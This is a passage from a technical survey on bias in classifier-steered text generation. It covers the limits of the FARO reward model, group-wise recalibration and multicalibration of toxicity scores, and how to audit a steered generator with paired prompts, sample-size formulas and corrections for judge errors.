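The reward model with equal averages satisfies demographic parity perfectly but produces a disparity of 48 percentage points, while the other violates it by 10 points and produces a disparity of less than 2. The proof therefore can't guarantee that FARO makes language models fairer, though this example doesn't show that it makes them less fair in practice. The guarantee for the reward model itself also relies on convexity, which the training loss of a neural network generally lacks.

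According to another result in the paper, training can increase a disparity by at most √(2 × KL). The formula uses the average KL over all prompts, so it can fail for a small group. Suppose 1% of prompts come from one group, and training changes only the answers to those prompts, raising the probability of one response from 50% to almost 100%. The average KL is about 0.007, which gives a limit of 12 percentage points, but the group's rate has risen by almost 50.

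The researchers tested FARO on three small language models, using PRISM, a set of preferences with information about the people who gave them. One test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. For its ambiguous questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, and the bias score measures how far the wrong answers follow stereotypes. In the other test, the reward model picked the best of ten responses to prompts that mention social groups. The toxicity ratio compares the selected responses with ones the model generated directly, so values below 1 mean that selection reduced toxicity. The ranges cover the three kinds of constraint.

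| Model | Bias score, original | Bias score, FARO | Toxicity ratio, original | Toxicity ratio, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8–13.0 | 0.712 | 0.193–0.462 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.0–10.9 | 1.007 | 0.925–0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 8.0–10.9 | 0.945 | 0.906–0.935 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on the ambiguous questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage points. For Gemma, demographic parity gave the best bias score and equalized odds gave the lowest toxicity. Toxicity fell only slightly for the other two models.

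It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints. The comparison was with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without constraints, so ordinary preference training could account for some of it. For Gemma, the original BBQ scores came from published results instead of the researchers' own runs.

In both tests, the reward model chose among existing answers, so the results in the table don't show whether fairness transfers to a language model trained against the reward. The researchers did vary β for Gemma and found the best balance of accuracy and fairness between 0.03 and 0.1. These values correspond to guidance strengths of about 10 to 33, where equal average rewards are the least reliable evidence of equality in the output.

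## Recalibrating scores by group

Recalibration corrects a classifier's scores without retraining the classifier. A developer collects texts with known labels and uses them to fit a function that replaces each score with a more accurate one. The most common methods use the same function for every text, so they can't correct errors that differ between groups. Newer methods can, but most of the evidence for them is about scores, and hardly any is about the text a steered generator writes.

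### One correction for every text

Two of the common methods work on the logit of a score s, z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a score of 0.5 and positive for higher scores. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T and turns the result back into a probability:

s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A T above 1 moves all scores toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Platt scaling uses a slope a and an offset b, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together:

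s′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for the new scores that minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − s′ᵢ)², with s′ᵢ ≤ s′ⱼ whenever sᵢ ≤ sⱼ

Here yᵢ is 1 if text i has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The method merges neighboring scores when the higher score has the lower observed rate of the attribute. If 60% of the texts that score 0.5 are non-toxic but only 50% of the texts that score 0.6 are, and there are equally many of each, the method changes both scores to 0.55.

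All three methods use only the score, so two texts with the same score get the same correction. The classifier in the earlier example, which has an overall ECE of zero, gives a "not toxic" score of 0.72 to all texts about group A and a sixth of the texts about group B. Of the texts with this score, 90% of those about A and 60% of those about B are non-toxic. The combined rate is 72%, which matches the score, so none of the methods changes the scores. Correcting them would take a temperature of 0.43 for the texts about A and 2.3 for those about B. Surana's toxicity classifier, for which the best temperature also changed nothing, may have had the same problem.

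For a reward model, a temperature is exactly a change of guidance strength. Rewards have no upper limit, so temperature scaling simply divides them by T, and a response's weight in the steering formula becomes

exp(r / T)^w = exp(r)^(w / T)

A temperature of 2 therefore has the same effect as halving the guidance strength w. It halves a bias of 0.5 against a dialect, but it also halves every real difference in quality. Platt scaling does no more, because its offset adds the same constant to every reward, and that constant cancels. Neither method changes the order of the drafts, so best-of-N still picks the same one. For a classifier's probabilities, changing the temperature is only approximately equivalent to changing w, and the approximation is closest for scores near 0.

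### A separate correction for each group

One remedy is to fit a separate recalibration function for each group. In the example, this raises the score of texts about A from 0.72 to 0.90 and lowers the score of the overrated texts about B from 0.72 to 0.60. The other texts about B keep their correct score of 0.96.

| Guidance strength | A's share before recalibration | A's share after |
|---|---|---|
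| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 6.5% |

At w = 1, recalibration restores A's full share. At higher strengths, A still loses some of its share because B's scores vary more than A's, and calibration doesn't change that. Recalibration also makes the output slightly less toxic, raising the non-toxic share from 94.2% to 94.9% at w = 5, because steering now removes more of the toxic texts about B.

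*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models that favor long responses. It estimates the average reward at each length with a locally weighted regression, which fits a line to responses of similar length and gives the closest ones the most influence. It then subtracts the estimated effect of length from each reward. A developer could treat dialects the same way by subtracting each dialect's average reward. This method needs no human labels, but it assumes that quality doesn't depend on length or dialect. If longer responses are better on average, the correction removes a real difference in quality.

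Separate corrections are harder to fit when groups overlap. With eight identities, a text can mention any of 256 combinations, and most of these will be rare. A developer needs 400 labeled texts to estimate a rate of 90% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and needs that many for each combination at each score level.

### The multicalibration algorithm

Multicalibration algorithms get around this by correcting whole groups, one after another, even if they overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard version:

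1. For every group and every score level v, find the rate u at which the attribute really occurs.
2. Multiply (v − u)² by the share of all texts that are in that group and at that level.
3. Where the product is largest, replace the score v with u.
4. Repeat until the products for each group add up to no more than a tolerance α.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 300 texts a "not toxic" score of 0.70. Of these texts, 100 are about Black men, 100 are about Black women, and 100 are about white women. 90% of the texts about Black men are non-toxic, compared with 70% of the texts about Black women and 70% of those about white women. The developer has defined only two groups, Black people and women.

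| Correction | Black men | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Black people at 0.70 get 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| women at 0.80 get 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Black people at 0.80 get 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first correction is right for Black people on average, but it introduces an error into the score for Black women, which had been correct. The second correction fixes that error and reveals the remaining one for Black men. In this example, every combination ends up with the right score, but the algorithm can't guarantee this for combinations that the developer hasn't defined as groups.

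Corrections can undo each other in this way, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between scores and labels. For texts with score v and an observed rate of u,

average of (v − Y)² = (v − u)² + u × (1 − u)

Replacing v with u removes the first term, leaves the second unchanged, and doesn't affect any other text. Each correction therefore lowers the Brier score by exactly the product in step 2. If a group's products still add up to more than α and there are m score levels, at least one product is larger than α/m, so the next correction lowers the Brier score by more than α/m. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 4/α² rounds, or 40,000 at α = 0.01, for a version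 that rounds scores to a fixed grid.

The tolerance protects large groups much better than small ones because the products depend on group size. At α = 0.001, the algorithm can stop with a typical error of 4.5 percentage points in a group that makes up half of the texts, and 32 points in a group that makes up 1%. A developer who cares about small groups needs a far lower tolerance and enough labels from those groups to make it meaningful.

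### Tests on toxicity scores and language-model answers

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the series of corrections with a single round of training. It adds the outputs of many small decision trees to the original score. Each tree applies two yes-or-no tests, such as whether the score is above 0.6 and whether the comment mentions Muslims, and adds a different amount for each combination of results. Training chooses the tests and amounts that minimize the squared error, so the developer doesn't have to divide the scores into levels first.

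One of their tests closely resembles Surana's. It uses a DistilBERT classifier, online comments from the same collection, and eight identity groups. The table gives the worst group's calibration error, measured with a version of ECE that uses smooth averages instead of bins. The ranges cover different numbers of score levels.

| Correction | Worst-group error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.119 |
| right average score in every group | 0.071 |
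| one group and score level at a time (MCBoost) | 0.065–0.091 |
| all groups at once, level by level (LSBoost) | 0.037–0.046 |
| tree ensemble | 0.025 |

The tree ensemble removed about four fifths of the error, and a second run brought no further improvement. However, Jin and colleagues didn't test a method that corrects all comments in the same way, such as isotonic regression, so some of the improvement may come from fixing errors that all the groups shared.

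Fedorova and colleagues did include that comparison. They predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, were correct. They grouped the answers by question topic and by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better, on four sets of questions.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
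|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| one for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| by topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The single correction for all answers produced 65% to 86% of the total improvement. The remaining improvement matters more for steering, because an error common to all texts has much less effect on group shares.

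The experiment also found a real case of errors that cancel. Among 87 computer-security answers that the topic-based predictor rated 70% to 80% likely to be correct, 74.7% were correct, which is within the predicted range. But in 34 of them the model had compared several plausible answers, and only half of those were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Fedorova and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. They didn't test steering, because they used the scores only to judge the answers of an unmodified language model.

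MCGrad, a method by Tax and colleagues at Meta, recalibrates scores without requiring a list of groups. The developer names features, such as age and country, and the method uses decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are miscalibrated. Each round starts from the previous round's scores, and the process stops when the error on held-out data begins to rise.

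On 11 sets of tabular data, mostly from the US census, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across all the groups that the features could form. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the tree ensemble by 12%. For groups named in advance, the tree ensemble did almost as well as MCGrad (51% against 54%), so MCGrad's advantage is mainly in groups that weren't named in advance. The error measure divides each group's error by the error that chance alone would produce, so small groups don't look worse just because of noise.

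MCGrad also beat Platt scaling in live tests on 24 of 27 models at Meta. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it lowered ECE for 86% but raised it by about 8% or more for one in ten. Tax and colleagues examined some of the worst results and found mostly mistakes by the models' developers, such as using training and test data from different populations.

Speed matters if a program has to correct the score of every candidate token. MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, however many groups there were, while the tree ensemble took 1.3 milliseconds with 1,000 groups. For a method like FUDGE, which scores 200 candidates per token, correcting the scores one by one would add about 4 milliseconds to each token with MCGrad and about a quarter of a second with the tree ensemble. For text, the features could be identity words or an estimate of the dialect, but none of the public tests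 of MCGrad used text.

### When group membership is unknown

A developer often has to guess which group a text belongs to, especially with dialects. Bharti and colleagues study what happens when a second classifier, the proxy, makes that guess. If the proxy is wrong about a fraction e of all texts, then

true group error ≤ error measured with the proxy + min(e, √(e × Brier score))

The first term in the brackets is a valid limit because a text that the proxy places correctly contributes equally to both errors, and a misplaced text can change the result by at most its share of the collection. The second term gives a tighter limit when the classifier's predictions are very accurate.

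In tests on census data and chest X-rays, multicalibrating with the proxy groups lowered the guaranteed limit on the true error from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for fluid around the lungs.

These errors are also weighted by the group's size, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for rare groups. Suppose 0.2% of texts are in African American English (AAE). A proxy that never detects the dialect is wrong about only 0.2% of texts, so the formula guarantees a weighted error of at most 0.002. But dividing by the group's share gives a limit of 1 for the error within AAE texts, which any classifier satisfies. The proxy's error rate has to be small compared with the group's share, and the usual AAE detector's error rate on web documents was far too high. Identity mentions are easier to detect because a word search finds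 most of them, although it misses indirect references.

### Which text to calibrate on

The labeled texts should be unsteered outputs of the generator, written in response to prompts that people actually use, because the formula for group shares averages the scores over exactly this kind of text. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor fitted on trivia questions may fail on politics. If a program steers one token at a time, the developer also has to check the scores of unfinished texts against how the finished texts turned out.

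Random samples contain few texts about small groups. A developer can ask the generator for more, but a story written in response to a request for a gay couple may differ from one in which a gay couple appears without being requested. It's therefore worth checking the corrected scores on at least some texts where the group appears without being requested.

The sample should also include disputed texts. Xu and colleagues trained their detoxification systems without the comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. Excluding such comments gives cleaner training data, but it would distort calibration. Suppose 100 comments have a toxicity score of 0.25. Most raters call 25 of them toxic, 50 are disputed, and 25 are clearly harmless. If a comment counts as toxic only when most raters say so, the score is correct. Without the disputed comments, half of the remaining 50 are toxic,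 and recalibration would wrongly raise the score to 0.50. The error would be greatest for groups whose texts raters disagree about most, which may well include AAE speakers.

### How steering can undo calibration

Steering changes the mix of texts, so scores that were calibrated on the unsteered output may not stay calibrated. They do stay calibrated if the program reweights whole texts by their score alone. Every text that scores 0.8 gets the same weight, 0.8^w, so if 80% of these texts were non-toxic before steering, 80% still are. The same is true within each group. Only the number of texts at each score changes, so the average score of the steered texts is still a valid estimate of the fraction that are non-toxic.

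With more than one prompt, the scores have to be calibrated separately for each prompt. Best-of-N often picks a draft that scores 0.8 if the other drafts for that prompt score low, but rarely if they score high. Steering therefore changes which prompts the texts scoring 0.8 come from, and so changes the share of those texts that are non-toxic.

Gradient steering offers no such protection. PPLM changes the generator's hidden states to raise the score, and this can produce texts that the generator would rarely write without steering. Labels on ordinary output provide little information about those texts, some of which may score well only because of a mistake in the classifier.

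Inconsistent scores for unfinished texts can also break calibration, because two texts with the same final score may get different weights during generation. Suppose half of the texts that end with a "not toxic" score of 0.9 mention gay people, and 96% of these are non-toxic, compared with 84% of the other half. If the score drops temporarily after the word "gay", as in the earlier neighbor example, steering removes a third of the texts that mention gay people. The non-toxic share at 0.9 then falls only from 90% to 88.8%, so a calibration check would barely detect this loss.

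Adding a second classifier can do more damage by making the first one's scores miscalibrated. Suppose a developer steers toward text that is both non-toxic and formal. Among texts with a "not toxic" score of 0.8, half are formal, and 90% of the formal texts and 70% of the informal ones are non-toxic. If the formality classifier gives the formal texts 0.9 and the informal ones 0.3, steering at w = 1 keeps formal texts at three times the rate of informal ones. The share of texts scored 0.8 that are non-toxic then rises from 80% to 85%. The same mechanism can explain why Perspective's high scores became unreliable after Welbl and colleagues detoxified their model with other methods. A developer can prevent this shift by treating each level of the second classifier's score as a group and multicalibrating the first classifier within those groups.

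### Calibration and equal error rates

Even perfectly calibrated scores usually treat the harmless texts of different groups differently. This is unavoidable if the groups' toxic shares differ, as Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Suppose toxic texts have the same average toxicity score x in both groups, and harmless texts have the same average y. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its toxic share p:

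p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so their toxic shares must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect classifier (x = 1 and y = 0), for which the left side is undefined.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a related result in 2017 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a filter flags a text:

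false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic. Suppose a filter has 80% precision for texts about group A and for texts about group B, so a flag is equally reliable for both, and it misses 25% of the toxic texts about each group. If 20% of the texts about A and 10% of the texts about B are toxic, the filter flags 4.7% of the harmless texts about A but 2.1% of the harmless texts about B.

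Choosing which of these to equalize involves values as well as statistics. Bharti and colleagues argue for calibration using the example of breast cancer, which is more common in older women. Requiring the same false positive rate for every age group could mean missing more cancers among older women. The argument is weaker for toxicity because raters who misread a dialect can record a difference between groups that doesn't exist, whereas the presence of a tumor doesn't depend on the observer. Calibration also conflicts with equalizing score distributions, which would keep group shares fixed. A more accurate classifier can ease the conflict with equal error rates because its scores come closer to the exception in the proof. It can't remove the conflict with equal distributions, because even a perfect classifier's scores would reproduce the difference between the groups' toxic shares.

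### Causal scores for words

The word-replacement method of Madhavan and Wadhawan, called Causal ATE (average treatment effect), corrects the scores of single words instead of whole texts:

ATE(word) = average of [score of the sentence − average score with the word replaced]

The outer average covers all sentences that contain the word, and a language model suggests likely replacements. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, gives an example in which Perspective gave a score of 0.92 to a sentence calling a group of people stupid. Replacing the group's name with other words gave an average score of 0.88, so the name had an effect of 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" lowered the score to 0.05, so "stupid" had an effect of 0.87.

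Madhavan and Wadhawan prove that the score of a harmless identity word can't exceed 0.25 in their simple model, where a sentence scores as high as its most toxic word. Let p be the fraction of sentences with the identity word that are toxic. They assume that each of these toxic sentences also contains a more toxic word, and that the words used to replace the identity word are less toxic than the rest of the sentence. Replacing the identity word therefore doesn't change the score of a toxic sentence, and it lowers the score of a harmless one by at most p. Harmless sentences are a fraction 1 − p of the total, so the average effect is at most p × (1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

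The first assumption fails for hostile sentences that contain no toxic word, which are also the ones classifiers tend to miss. And a lower score isn't automatically a more accurate one. On one of the two datasets, three neural networks already scored "gay" at 0.00, and the causal method raised this to between 0.05 and 0.11. (The networks may have overfitted, as the paper notes.)

Causal ATE also has a different aim from calibration, which tries to make scores match how often text is toxic. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so the limit on the word's causal score would be 0.24. That limit isn't an estimate of the share of such comments that are toxic, and Bayes' theorem wouldn't justify using it as a probability in a steering formula. Using it could still do less harm than using 0.58 if the generator mostly uses the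 word harmlessly. Calibrating on the generator's own text would directly account for differences between how the generator and the commenters use the word, but it requires new labels, while Causal ATE can work with an existing classifier.

### Generated text before and after a correction

Apparently no one has published a comparison of text generated before and after recalibrating a steering classifier by group. The closest experiments correct for identity bias in other ways.

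Madhavan and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and Meta's OPT, with a penalty based on the causal scores of the words they generated. OPT's chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 fell from 23.7% to 12.0% on harmless prompts but stayed at 96.6% on toxic ones. The fine-tuned models also lost less of their ability to predict sentences about minorities than the detoxified models of Welbl and colleagues. Part of that advantage may come from milder detoxification, given the lack of progress on toxic prompts. The comparison used prediction loss, which can fail to show a large fall in a group's share of the output.

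*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) makes the correction in the reward model. The researchers trained a toxicity classifier on several related tasks at once to make it less biased against identity words, then used it as the reward for training GPT-2. They report less toxic text than earlier methods produced, including after prompts about gender, race and religion. Toxicity after such prompts is a useful measure, but it doesn't show how often the model mentions a group unprompted.

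Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, correct the generator as it produces text instead of calibrating the classifier. They found that DExperts reduced toxicity the most among the methods they compared but worsened GPT-2's social bias. Their method adjusts a small number of the generator's parameters so that its next word depends less on gender or race and is less likely to be toxic. They report that it reduces both toxicity and bias. The method does not need calibrated scores, but like strong demographic parity, it treats every difference between groups as an error, including real ones.

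## Auditing a steered generator for unequal outputs

An audit measures the generator's output, which is what people read, because calibration tests cover only the classifier. A classifier can be calibrated within every group and still reduce a group's share of the text, and a badly calibrated one may do little harm when steering is weak. The audit compares outputs across groups with steering off and then on, which shows how much of any gap the steering added.

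The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the groups to compare and the harms to look for.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in identity or dialect, and some open prompts that mention no group.
3. Generate texts from every prompt at w = 0 and at several guidance strengths, leaving all other sampling settings unchanged.
4. Have a judge label the texts. The judge can be a person, a classifier or a language model, but not the classifier that did the steering.
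5. Compare the groups at each strength, and trace any change to the generator or the classifier.

### Groups, harms and prompts

The groups and harms to test depend on what the system is for. A story generator can leave people out or portray them badly, while a customer-service chatbot is more likely to give worse answers to people who write in a dialect. The steering strengths tested should include the one the developer plans to use and at least one well above it, because a higher exponent makes a small scoring error easier to detect.

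Paired prompts are identical except for the identity they mention. For *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues wrote ten templates, five about respect (such as "XYZ was known for") and five about jobs (such as "XYZ had a part-time job as"). They replaced XYZ with phrases such as "The woman", "The man" and "The gay person", and compared GPT-2's continuations.

Ten templates may be too few, because small changes in wording can matter more than the difference between groups. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) reports that 9.4% of Stable Diffusion's images showed women for the prompt "A portrait photo of an attorney", and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work". *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) reports that the same generator produced women 22.6% of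 the time when asked for a photo with the face of "one person", and 54.8% of the time with "a person".

Names can signal an identity without stating it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested a language model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with matching income, loan and credit score but different applicant names. They used 15 typically Black and 15 typically white names, so the associations of a single name couldn't determine the result. They also made placebo pairs, in which both names came from the same racial group. If a generator's text changes as much between two white names as between a white and a Black name, the change isn't evidence of racial bias.

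Dialect pairs are harder to write. Automatic rewriting can produce sentences that nobody would say, so speakers of the dialect should write the prompts or at least check them.

Auditors need open prompts, such as a request for a story about a family moving house, to measure how often a generator mentions a group unprompted. Paired prompts can't measure this because they already mention the group.

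### A measure for each kind of unequal output

| Unequal output | Prompts | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| a group's share | open prompts | odds that a text mentions the group, with and without steering |
| portrayal of a group | pairs that differ in identity | share of texts with negative regard |
| service to dialect speakers | the same request in two dialects | share of answers that are correct, relevant or refusals |

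Odds suit the first measure because steering multiplies a group's odds. For the other two, the effect of steering is the change in the gap between groups:

effect of steering = [h_A(w) − h_B(w)] − [h_A(0) − h_B(0)]

Here h_A(w) is the share of texts about group A that show the harm at steering strength w. Suppose 12% of texts about A and 10% of texts about B are negative without steering, and 9% and 3% are negative with it. Steering lowers the rate for both groups but widens the gap between them from 2 percentage points to 6, so the effect is 4 points.

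An audit needs a separate measure of regard, the social impression a text gives of the people in it, because ordinary sentiment tools miss much of it. For example, two popular tools rated the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues had three people label each of 360 generated texts for both sentiment and regard. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.95 for texts about respect but 0.70 for texts about jobs. For jobs, the correlation between an automatic sentiment score and human judgments of regard was only 0.54.

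They then trained a regard classifier, which was right 78% to 79% of the time. Its test set had only 30 texts, so the true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%. A later version reached 80% on test data. An auditor who uses such a classifier needs to measure its errors on the texts being audited.

The annotators saw "XYZ" in place of the identity word, so the word couldn't influence them. Auditors can hide identity words from any judge in the same way. Masking words doesn't work for dialect, and it can hide an insult that depends on who the target is.

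Sheng and colleagues used a similar design in their later work on controlling bias. They generated 1,000 texts for each group without a control phrase and 1,000 with one before the prompt, then compared the gaps in negative regard between groups. The phrase meant to reduce bias narrowed the gap for every pair of groups.

When an audit compares dialects, questions with known answers are the easiest to score because checking them doesn't require judging style. For open-ended requests, raters can compare the steered and unsteered answers without knowing which is which.

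### How many texts an audit needs

To tell two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, an auditor needs roughly this many texts per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. For rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 680 texts per group. With 500 per group, the number in the 2019 regard study, the chance of detecting this difference is about two thirds.

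Measuring how steering changes the gap between two groups takes more texts than measuring the gap at one strength, because the estimate combines four uncertain rates instead of two. If both groups have a rate of 10% without steering, and steering raises one group's rate to 15%, detecting that change takes about 1,250 texts for each group at each of the two strengths, or 5,000 in total.

Detecting a change in a group's share can also require large samples. If 1% of unsteered stories have a gay character and steering halves that to 0.5%, the auditor needs about 4,700 stories at each steering strength to detect the drop.

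These figures assume independent texts. An auditor who draws 68 continuations from each of ten prompts has 680 texts, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of just 0.05 between them, the 680 texts estimate a group's overall rate about as precisely as 156 independent ones would. Comparing groups on the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, but it's still better to write more prompts and draw fewer texts from each.

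Pairing helps most when the output hardly varies from one run to the next. Tripathy and Buckmann's model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two applicants got different decisions in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favor of the white name and 10 in favor of the Black one. Tripathy and Buckmann applied McNemar's test, which uses only these 22 pairs, and found no sign of bias. The margin of error for the gap is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points without pairing. Pairing helps less with a generator that samples its words at random, because it will often write different texts for the same prompt.

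### Many comparisons and small groups

An audit of eight groups with three measures at four steering strengths makes 96 comparisons. Even if steering had no effect, about five of them would look significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 96, keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it raises the number of texts needed per group from 680 to about 1,620.

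Making fewer comparisons takes less work. The auditor can choose a few main ones before generating any text and treat the rest as leads to check in a second audit with new samples. Testing for a trend as w rises also replaces several comparisons per group with one.

Intersecting groups make both problems worse. Eight identities form 28 pairs, and most of the pairs will be rare in the output. An audit of portrayal can get around this by prompting for texts about Black women directly. But if Black women appear in one open-ended story in a thousand, collecting 680 such stories means generating about 680,000.

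With a small sample, the auditor should report the range of rates that fit the data. If 5 of 50 texts about a group are hostile, the true rate could be from about 4% to 21%, so reporting "no significant difference" would be misleading. A statistical model can narrow the range by using data from larger groups, for example by assuming that the rate for Black women resembles the rates for Black people and for women. That assumption can hide the most important case, in which a classifier works well for both larger groups but badly for Black women.

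### Generator or classifier

The model bias is the difference between the unsteered output (w = 0) and the target, and the guidance bias is the further change when steering is applied. An auditor with access to the classifier's scores can divide the guidance bias further by using the scores of unsteered texts to predict how steering should change a group's share.

Suppose 10% of the unsteered texts are about group A. The auditor averages s⁵ over each group's texts and gets 0.20 for A and 0.40 for the rest. Steering at w = 5 should therefore halve A's odds, which would lower its share to 5.3%. The auditor then labels a sample of the texts, recalibrates the scores within each group, and repeats the calculation. The averages are now 0.36 and 0.40, which would give A a share of 9.1%. A's share of the actual steered output is 3.0%.

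| Cause | Loss in A's share |
|---|---|
| differences that remain with calibrated scores | 0.9 points |
| miscalibration | 3.8 points |
| other effects of the steering method | 2.3 points |

The last row is the gap between the predicted 5.3% and the actual 3.0%. Inconsistent scores for unfinished text or a cut-off that removes rare tokens can cause such a gap. Steering the same generator with the recalibrated scores would test the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, A's share should recover by about as much as the calculation predicts.

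Outsiders usually can't see the scores or set w to 0, but they can send paired prompts and compare regard, answer quality and refusals. They can also count group shares in answers to open prompts. Repeating the same prompts after each update shows whether the gaps have changed. If the developer has published the unsteered model, its output can serve as the baseline. If the steering classifier is a public service, outsiders can also send it pairs of sentences and compare the scores.

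Without the baseline, outsiders can show that a gap exists but not what caused it. They also can't see the drafts a filter rejected, so if the filter removes every draft about a group, it looks as though the generator never wrote about that group.

### When the comparison is with training data

Some audits compare the output with the training data instead of the unsteered generator. This works only if the two describe comparable situations. Seshadri and colleagues measured the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images for 62 occupations and in training images whose captions mentioned the same occupations. They define amplification as

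|share in generated images − 50%| − |share in training images − 50%|

On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. But 59.5% of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People mention gender more often when it's unexpected. Captions gave the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training images, compared with 30% of the male mechanics. The training images therefore included many exceptions whose captions, unlike the neutral prompts, specified the gender.

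| Training captions and prompts | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| any caption with the occupation | 12.57 |
| captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| both restrictions | 4.35 |
| the captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification. When a caption says "female mechanic", the generator draws a woman, so those cases can show hardly any amplification. Amplification was 2.05 points when the prompts were captions that don't state gender. Still, most of the original 12.57 points came from the mismatch.

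Comparing steered with unsteered output avoids this problem, as long as the prompts are the same at every strength.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A biased judge can make equal outputs look unequal. Suppose 5% of a generator's texts are toxic in each of two groups, and the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless texts about group A and 2% of those about group B. The audit then reports these rates:

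A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.0%

B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

The audit measures more than twice as much toxicity in the texts about A, although there is no real difference. Real classifiers also make errors that differ between groups. For example, *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective overrates the toxicity of German text.

The correction follows from the same arithmetic. Let θ be the true rate, t the judge's sensitivity (the share of toxic texts it catches), and f its false positive rate. Then

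reported rate = θ × t + (1 − θ) × f = f + θ × (t − f)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For group A this is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, and for group B it is (0.064 − 0.02) / 0.88, both of which equal 5%. The formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with t and f estimated from a sample that people have labeled.

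An auditor has to estimate t and f separately for each group. If the auditor used a false positive rate of 6% for both groups, the corrected rates would be 9.5% for A and 0.5% for B. The gap would grow from 7.6 to 9.0 points, so a shared correction can be worse than no correction.

Teo and colleagues apply the same idea to group shares in their method, CLEAM. They had people label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared the labels with a gender classifier's estimates. For one generator, StyleGAN2, 64.2% of the faces were women's. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, because it misclassified 5.3% of the women but only 1.7% of the men. CLEAM's correction is

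(0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638

This reduced the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. Some earlier papers claimed fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, which is smaller than the error of the classifier they used to measure them.

Classifier errors distort a group's measured share much more when the group is rare. The gender classifier for Stable Diffusion wrongly labeled 2.5% of men as women. If only 1% of the images had shown women, it would have labeled about 3.5% as women. Without a correction, an identity or dialect detector with a similar error rate would be nearly useless for measuring the share of a group that appears in 1% of outputs.

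### The price of the correction

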